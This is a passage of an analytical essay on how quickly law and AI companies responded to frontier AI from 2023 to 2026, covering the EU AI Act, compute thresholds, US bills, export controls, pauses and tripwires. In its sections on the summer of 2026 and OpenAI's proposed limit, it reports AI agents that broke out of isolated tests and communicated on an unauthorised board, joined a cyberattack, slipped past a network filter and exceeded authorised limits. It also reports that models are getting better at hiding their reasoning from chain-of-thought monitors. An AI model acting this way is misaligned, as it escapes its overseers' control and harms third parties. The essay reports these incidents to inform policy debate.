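| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on rules for general-purpose models | 2.6 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| February 2025 | Bans apply | 3.8 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 4.3 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 5.3 |
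| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses apply (postponed from August 2026) | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (postponed from August 2027) | 7.3 |

The Act took 1,198 days from proposal to entry into force. If AI models' time horizon doubles every 207 days, or about every seven months, it grows about 55-fold in that time:

2^(1,198/207) ≈ 55

At the four-month doubling time of more recent models, it grows about 900-fold, so AI would change much more before a similar law proposed today took effect.

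Any law that took 1,198 days to pass would produce these same ratios, whatever its content, so the ratios do not measure how badly the EU failed. A ban on social scoring, for example, does not become 55 times weaker because models can complete longer programming tasks. A quicker procedure might have produced a worse law. If the EU had adopted the proposal within a year, the Act would have been in force before ChatGPT was released and would have had no chapter on models like it. Legislators would then have had to amend the Act.

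The wait for rules is better measured separately for each problem. About three years and eight months passed between ChatGPT's release and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs. The EU's duties for such tools will apply in December 2027, more than nine years later. Hiring software has surely changed less over that time than language models, yet Europeans will have waited more than twice as long for rules on it, so the pace of the technology cannot be the main reason for the delay. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools largely because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready and companies had lobbied for more time.

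The EU used soft law to fill in the details for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote a code of practice in under a year, which developers can sign to demonstrate compliance. Most leading developers signed, though Meta refused. Thierer's remedy of soft law was quick here, but developers had a good reason to sign, because the binding duties applied to them whether or not they signed.

### Why training computing became a weaker guide

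The AI Act uses the amount of computation in training to pick out the most capable models before anyone has tested them. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while American laws and bills mostly use 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and that number is harder to dispute than a claim about what the model can do.

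The training total does not include the computing that models use while they answer, which now accounts for much of their progress. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) therefore argues that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in 10 percent of its attempts, and a program can check whether an answer is right. If the user lets the model try 20 times, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. The 20 attempts use 20 times as much computing as one, but the training total is unchanged. A model below the legal threshold can therefore outperform a model above it. Repeated attempts help most on tasks where success is easy to recognise, such as breaking into a computer.

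A threshold set in money becomes outdated for another reason, the falling cost of training. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at cloud prices. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a company could match today's $300 million model for $100 million next year, and the law would not cover the new model.

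The AI Act allows for some of this. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can add a model below it to the list on other grounds, such as the number of users. Regulators can still reasonably use training compute to decide which developers to examine first, but it is a poor basis for leaving the others unexamined.

### American law without a federal statute

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. A president can issue such an order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

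States have done most of the lawmaking. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI, forbidding AI systems to provide therapy since August 2025 and expressly covering employers' use of AI in its civil rights law since January 2026. A tech trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). American legislatures can evidently pass laws on AI while the subject is still new.

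Keeping those laws has been harder. Colorado passed a broad law on AI in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying that the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a bill on frontier models cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In both states, the obstacle was powerful opposition rather than the pace of the technology.

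Those opponents want federal law to override state law, which lawyers call preemption. The CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December 2026 that companies face contradictory demands, such as laws that require them to verify users' ages but restrict the data they would need to do so (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association assumes. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If Congress overrides state laws before it writes federal ones, there would be no rules in the meantime. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

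### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the federal government stopped a frontier model within days, without any new law. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law against two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of export law directly against AI models rather than chips.

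Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found what the government described as a way around those safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models.

Because export law restricts foreign access, the order barred foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic complied by cutting off all users (Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)). About 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos in late June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

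The response was fast enough to meet almost any version of the timing condition. But the government had not published a standard for the models, so Anthropic could not have known in advance what would satisfy officials, and outsiders cannot tell how much safer the models were on 30 June than on 12 June. The law also forced officials to regulate users by nationality, although they were concerned about what the models could do. In Bennett Moses's terms, this was an old rule that fitted a new activity badly.

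### Federal bills in December 2026

As of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, though its members had proposed many.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, independent audits, emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut systems down; officials could order a shutdown | In a House committee since July |
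| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in September |
| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models, override of state laws | Under negotiation in September |
| American AI Security Act | Government review before release | Introduced in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties, emergency powers | Outline only |

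*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) surveys several of these bills, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on the Senate draft. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

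The biggest change during the year was in how the main House bill treats the states. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed this to a bar on new state duties for developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Obernolte presented it as a way for regulation to keep pace without undermining innovation (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan proposed that any state law more protective than the federal one should survive. Obernolte had not agreed by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The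 SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want a federal minimum, "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under a federal minimum, somebody, probably a judge, would have to decide which of two different laws is more protective.

Quick drafting also has drawbacks. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have applied to it.

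Congress can move quickly when enough members agree. A bill introduced in September would speed up permits for energy projects and make large data centres pay for the grid connections they need. The House passed it by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December and sent it to Trump (Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026)). Three measures to restrict exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China were also close to passing, because congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. Nvidia had successfully lobbied against a similar measure a year earlier (Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress became less sympathetic to Nvidia over that year, though chips changed little.

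### Making law faster

One remedy for slow legislation is to give officials powers in advance, as Parliament did with the factory inspectors of 1833. American drug law shows that the results depend heavily on how officials define what they restrict. Since 1984 they have been able to ban a new drug temporarily without the usual full review. In 2011 they used this power to ban five synthetic forms of cannabis, and manufacturers slightly altered the molecules and sold the new versions. In 2018 officials banned all close chemical relatives of fentanyl at once. The Government Accountability Office later found that police and customs officers encountered about 90 percent fewer of these substances in the next two years than in the previous two, although China's own ban in 2019 probably contributed to the drop. Deaths from ordinary fentanyl kept rising. An agency that could restrict only named AI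 models would face the same problem as the 2011 ban, since a developer can retrain a model and rename it.

Delegation also requires an agency that can use the power it is given. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. She puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

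Another remedy is to give a law an expiry date, so that legislators have to reconsider it. In practice they often renew it. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, to protect a young industry. It extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, although the industry was no longer young. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set an expiry date of 2005 for sixteen surveillance powers, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The other two did not lapse until 2020. This record gives reason to doubt that a three-year freeze on state AI laws would last only three years. Even if it did, as the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia told the December panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Xavier would instead have public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months. This would catch problems sooner but take a great deal of officials' time,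 and he acknowledges that nobody has tested his framework.

Deadlines for regulators achieve little by themselves. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found in 1985 that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only about 14 percent of the deadlines Congress had set. Kornbluh therefore recommends default rules that take effect automatically when an agency misses a deadline, and cites hazardous waste as a precedent. In 1984 Congress ordered the agency to set treatment standards for this waste in stages. If it missed the final deadline in May 1990, nobody could put the remaining untreated waste in landfills, so companies that would normally have fought the standards had a reason to want them on time. The agency issued the last major set that May, although a court struck down part of it in 1992.

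The effect of a default rule depends on whom it favours. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, could delay it only by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress reversed the default by requiring the FDA to approve a new drug before a company could sell it.

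The American AI Security Act resembles the older rule. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a new model, or 60 with an extension, and if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The bill protects developers from endless delay, but an administration that wanted no reviews could prevent them by understaffing the reviewers. The EU's high-risk rules had no automatic default in either direction. When the standards were late, the Commission could have written substitutes but did not have to, and the EU moved the deadline.

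Officials can also use AI to work faster. In 2025 the British government tested a program that sorts responses to public consultations, using more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. It reported that the program found nearly the same themes as human analysts, though the government was assessing its own product. Faster enforcement is riskier. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, much simpler than modern AI, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The system compared their fortnightly payments with an average of their annual income, which gave wrong answers for people with irregular work. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before it stopped.

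Even reliable AI would shorten only part of the process. Suppose reading comments and drafting text took six of the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force. If AI had done that work instantly, the Act would still have taken 33 months. Most of the rest was negotiation between governments and members of parliament who wanted different laws, and they would still have had to settle those disagreements.

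## Pauses, tripwires and speed limits for AI, 2023–2026

AI companies can slow down without waiting for legislation, since no law requires them to start the next training run. Researchers began asking them to stop in 2023. By the end of 2026, two leading companies had each suspended some of their work for weeks, and the head of one of them wanted Congress to make every American developer wait.

### The letter of March 2023

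Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, called in an open letter for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

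No leading laboratory paused. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later described as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Elon Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering his own AI company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls in *An Alien Mind* that a research project in mid-2023 produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale up reasoning models. The letter asked only for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so this research might have continued even if OpenAI had complied.

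The letter lacked the advantages of the biologists' 1974 letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, and their companies got their money mostly from investors rather than a public agency. The letter's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether an enforceable pause would have held.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks that a pause in 2023 "made little sense". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He says that models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them to prevent later misbehaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research. But he also says that a slowdown now would give the public time to deliberate, and legislators could have used such time in 2023,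 when European governments were still rewriting the AI Act to cover models like GPT-4.

### Promises to stop later

Developers preferred to promise that they would act if their models became dangerous. In these tripwire commitments, a developer names a capability and a protective step to take when a model reaches it. Anthropic published the first major set in September 2023, with safety levels loosely based on those of biological laboratories. The company promised to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

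Some of these promises affected what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters against requests about biological weapons and stronger protection against theft, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. The promise changed how Anthropic released the model but did not noticeably slow the next one.

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Semafor reported that under the rewritten policy, the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one, much as Joliot feared losing credit to physicists who kept publishing. But the leading companies are usually close together, so Anthropic no longer has to pause when competition makes a pause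 most useful.

Tripwires can also be badly placed. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improving AI is too permissive and that its indicators can't be measured. One way to reach the threshold is for AI to produce a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Three or more generations could pass before the tripwire took effect. The post proposes halting when an independent body finds that METR's 50 percent time horizon has passed two months.

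But two months is about 330 hours of work, far beyond what METR's tests could reliably measure in May 2026. Without better tests, nobody could tell whether a model had crossed the proposed tripwire.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, in a cybersecurity exercise. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's investigation found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the exercise would be scored. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's models had been able to use such a board for months of training, and that the company noticed only after the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had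 broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

The attacks did little damage, but the company with the best access to the agents had missed months of unauthorised communication between them. This was a serious failure of recognition, the first term in the timing condition.

Employees of AI companies had also published a letter in July calling for preparations to slow frontier development if that became necessary, but not for an immediate stop. The letter's phrase "pacing the frontier" became the usual name for the idea, and the Hugging Face attack gave the letter's readers a concrete reason to adopt it.

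OpenAI then paused some of its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that the unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's tripwire policy. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

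A second pause soon followed, after an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

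These pauses set OpenAI back, but it is hard to say by how much. By 22 November the company was publishing scores for GPT-6.2 and for an even better internal model. It may have done most of the training for both before September, or resumed work soon afterwards.

### Amodei's three essays

Amodei called for stronger measures in each of three essays that year. In June, he used the Collingridge dilemma to explain his earlier caution in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the worst risks. Anthropic had therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei thought Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws, had ended the uncertainty, at least for cybersecurity.

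He now wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether an aircraft may fly. Qualified outsiders would test whether large models could enable cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate research that made the other dangers worse. The government could block a model's deployment only on these four grounds, with protection against political favouritism.

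By September he had concluded that testing finished models was not enough and that AI development had to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which made him fear that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His 2023 objection also no longer applied, because researchers could now study real misbehaviour in existing models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

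NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he would use the time to fix faults in monitoring and containment, improve alignment (training models to do what people intend), learn to interpret what happens inside models, and design better tests. He preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. A model that reached a specified ability would need evidence of specified safety properties before it could advance. Companies might need exemptions from competition law to agree on such limits, because the law normally bars rivals from jointly restricting output.

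In the third essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the benefits of AI, the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He then proposed five principles for an American law, which Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

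| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic already did |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A study of alignment, monitoring and security before training or internal use | Published risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or licensed body, with power to block training, internal use or release | Used outside testers |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent staff with access like an employee's | Admitted METR |
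| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps improve later ones | Began a 14-day trial |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set abilities without matching safety | Delayed one training run |

In June he had asked for regulators to have power over deployment, but by November he wanted them to be able to stop training and internal use too. The incidents explain the change, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. The fifth principle resembles the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, except that it would bind every company. That is consistent with Anthropic's reason for withdrawing the promise, because a law would remove the fear of falling behind an American rival that did not stop.

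How much the principles achieve would depend on the details. Mowshowitz agrees with most of them but doubts that risk reports and audits would have much force, because a company could choose to satisfy only the letter of the rule. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and keeps a separate policy for its own use. He also thinks that embedded evaluators have received less access than promised, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. METR's redacted report on Anthropic supports this view.

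### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. The delay was at least six weeks, and the company would extend it if safety work went badly. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security and alignment and was moving more than 100 others. It said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems and had built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic had postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

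These are changes in behaviour, though the public evidence for them comes mostly from Anthropic. Their effect on speed is modest. METR had estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Stopping all work for six weeks every year would lower its average pace only from 2 times the old one to about 1.8, and the company actually delayed just one stage of one model.

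The 14-day wait addresses the feedback loop more directly. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

A simple bound shows what such a rule could do. Suppose a model takes b days to build, then waits w days, and only then do developers begin building its successor with its help. The number of successive generations in a year is at most

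365 / (b + w)

| Build time | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

If a model takes 90 days to build, the 14-day wait makes little difference. The wait matters more as building gets faster, which is when people would have the most trouble keeping up. However quickly AI builds models, a 90-day wait limits it to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait to about 26. Anthropic's trial would therefore do little to contain the runaway process it is meant to prevent, while the proposed law would contain it fairly well if the bound held.

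But the bound assumes that developers don't start the next model during the wait, and Amodei's rule doesn't forbid them from starting. They could begin at once with an older model's help and bring in the new one after the wait, which would delay AI's contribution to research without stopping the research. With a 90-day build and a 14-day wait, the company would still finish four models a year, and each new model would be unavailable for only the first 16 percent of its successor's development. With a 90-day wait, the new model would be unavailable for all of its successor's development and would help with the model after that.

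The bound also doesn't limit how much each generation improves, so two large steps a year can take a company as far as four small ones. A developer might release a series of minor updates, none of which counts as advancing the frontier, or use the waiting model for "safety" research that also makes models more useful, as training on human ratings did. Somebody outside the company would have to decide what counts as a new frontier model or as safety research, and would need the access to check.

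### OpenAI's proposed limit

Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November, based on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* discloses the company's internal scores for log-perplexity, another name for the loss in scaling laws. OpenAI measures it on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with the score |
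|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

The middle column is a conversion that assumes natural logarithms. The changes look small, but Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects AI to contribute to pretraining research too, perhaps leading to a sudden run of advances as early as 2027. He doubts that safety research would keep up.

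He therefore wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they can monitor models better. Companies now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he thinks this method is weakening, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He gives a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a milestone that would permit further progress.

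One advantage of a limit on perplexity over a list of dangerous abilities is that developers can apply it before anyone knows what the next model will do, since scaling laws predict loss much better than abilities. A perplexity limit also accounts for better algorithms, which a limit on training compute misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two METR researchers who welcome the measure for pacing AI development, though one doubts that it is exactly the right one.

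Its main weakness is that it covers only pretraining. As Mowshowitz points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining and from letting models reason before answering. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model, but allowed most of the reasoning models that made AI agents useful. OpenAI acknowledges this gap. It also acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different test data. No one knows the lowest possible score, and small gains near that floor may bring large increases in ability.

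OpenAI's proposal does not specify a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. It also leaves undecided who would verify that a company had reached the milestone. So far OpenAI has given up some secrecy, which may help its competitors, but it has not committed to stopping at any point.

### Rivals, regulators and the size of the delays

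The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals will continue. When Anthropic raised the possibility in June, a sceptic told Scientific American that, leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". Google kept releasing frontier models through the autumn. Amodei agrees that voluntary restraint is not enough, because one careless company could endanger everyone, and he argues for legislation on that basis. Legislation would answer the objection for American companies but not for foreign ones.

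Amodei says the American lead over China is usually no more than six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A six-week delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. If every 90-day wait set American developers back by 90 days and China did not slow down, two to four waits would eliminate it. Amodei would preserve the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips while seeking an agreement with Beijing. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American progress would probably slow them somewhat. Still, the proposal would be much safer with an agreement than without one.

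Other critics think the rules would mainly protect established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that firms with large legal departments would write rules that keep newcomers out. The proposed law would not cover most start-ups, because they do not train frontier models, but it would make it more expensive for a new competitor to reach the frontier. Anthropic also has an interest in seeming both powerful and responsible. It listed its shares eleven days before it announced the delay, and they rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise suggests that investors saw little harm in the delay, though it does not prove that the delay was a marketing exercise.

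Le Pogam's better point is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. This is unfair to the June essay, which asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions. But the worry is reasonable, since the government had shut down two Anthropic models that same month without a published standard. A fixed waiting period addresses this worry better than a licence, because an official needs less expertise to enforce it than to judge whether a model is safe. The official would still have to judge which models are significantly more capable.

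People who fear that AI could escape control altogether consider all these measures far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but now thinks it is more like 85. He supposes that once AI builds its own successors, six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Six of the trial's 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, which is well short of the one to two years that Amodei himself said would be valuable. Six of the proposed law's 90-day waits would add up to almost a year and a half, which might be long enough by that standard.

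Häggström wants AI development to stop. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei replied that other countries would not stop. This leaves open whether everyone should stop if everyone were willing to, and Mowshowitz asks him to answer that question directly.

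### Washington and Beijing

The American government has preferred promises to binding limits. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an external auditor and a responsible committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported the same day that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Amodei's waiting period would need Trump's signature, or enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

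The accord may still be useful, because a company that admits auditors will find it harder to hide a broken promise. Altman has also suggested that signatories discuss perplexity limits as part of the standards they agreed to develop. But the accord contains no limit that would require anyone to stop training.

Talks with China have begun with an even smaller step. After Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Neither government had to disclose or delay its training runs, so the arrangement avoids the dispute over inspection and the order of disarmament that ended the Baruch Plan. An agreement to slow down would revive that dispute, because a foreign observer outside a data centre cannot tell whether a model is being held back for the 90 days.

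### What changed behaviour

| Step | What companies did differently | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | No leading laboratory stopped | – |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Withdrew the unconditional version in 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's August pause | Stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest run | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | Suspended tool use by its best models and shelved a release | OpenAI |
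| Anthropic's delay | Postponed pretraining and reassigned staff | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Began a trial with no published results | Anthropic |
| Perplexity limit | Published scores but set no limit | – |
| White House accord | Promised controls and auditors | Each signatory |

The pauses with the clearest effects came after a company found a fault in its own systems. OpenAI announced its second pause within five days of the incident that prompted it, whereas the EU's rules on general-purpose models took years. Companies could act this fast, and resume whenever they chose, because they needed nobody's consent. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold.
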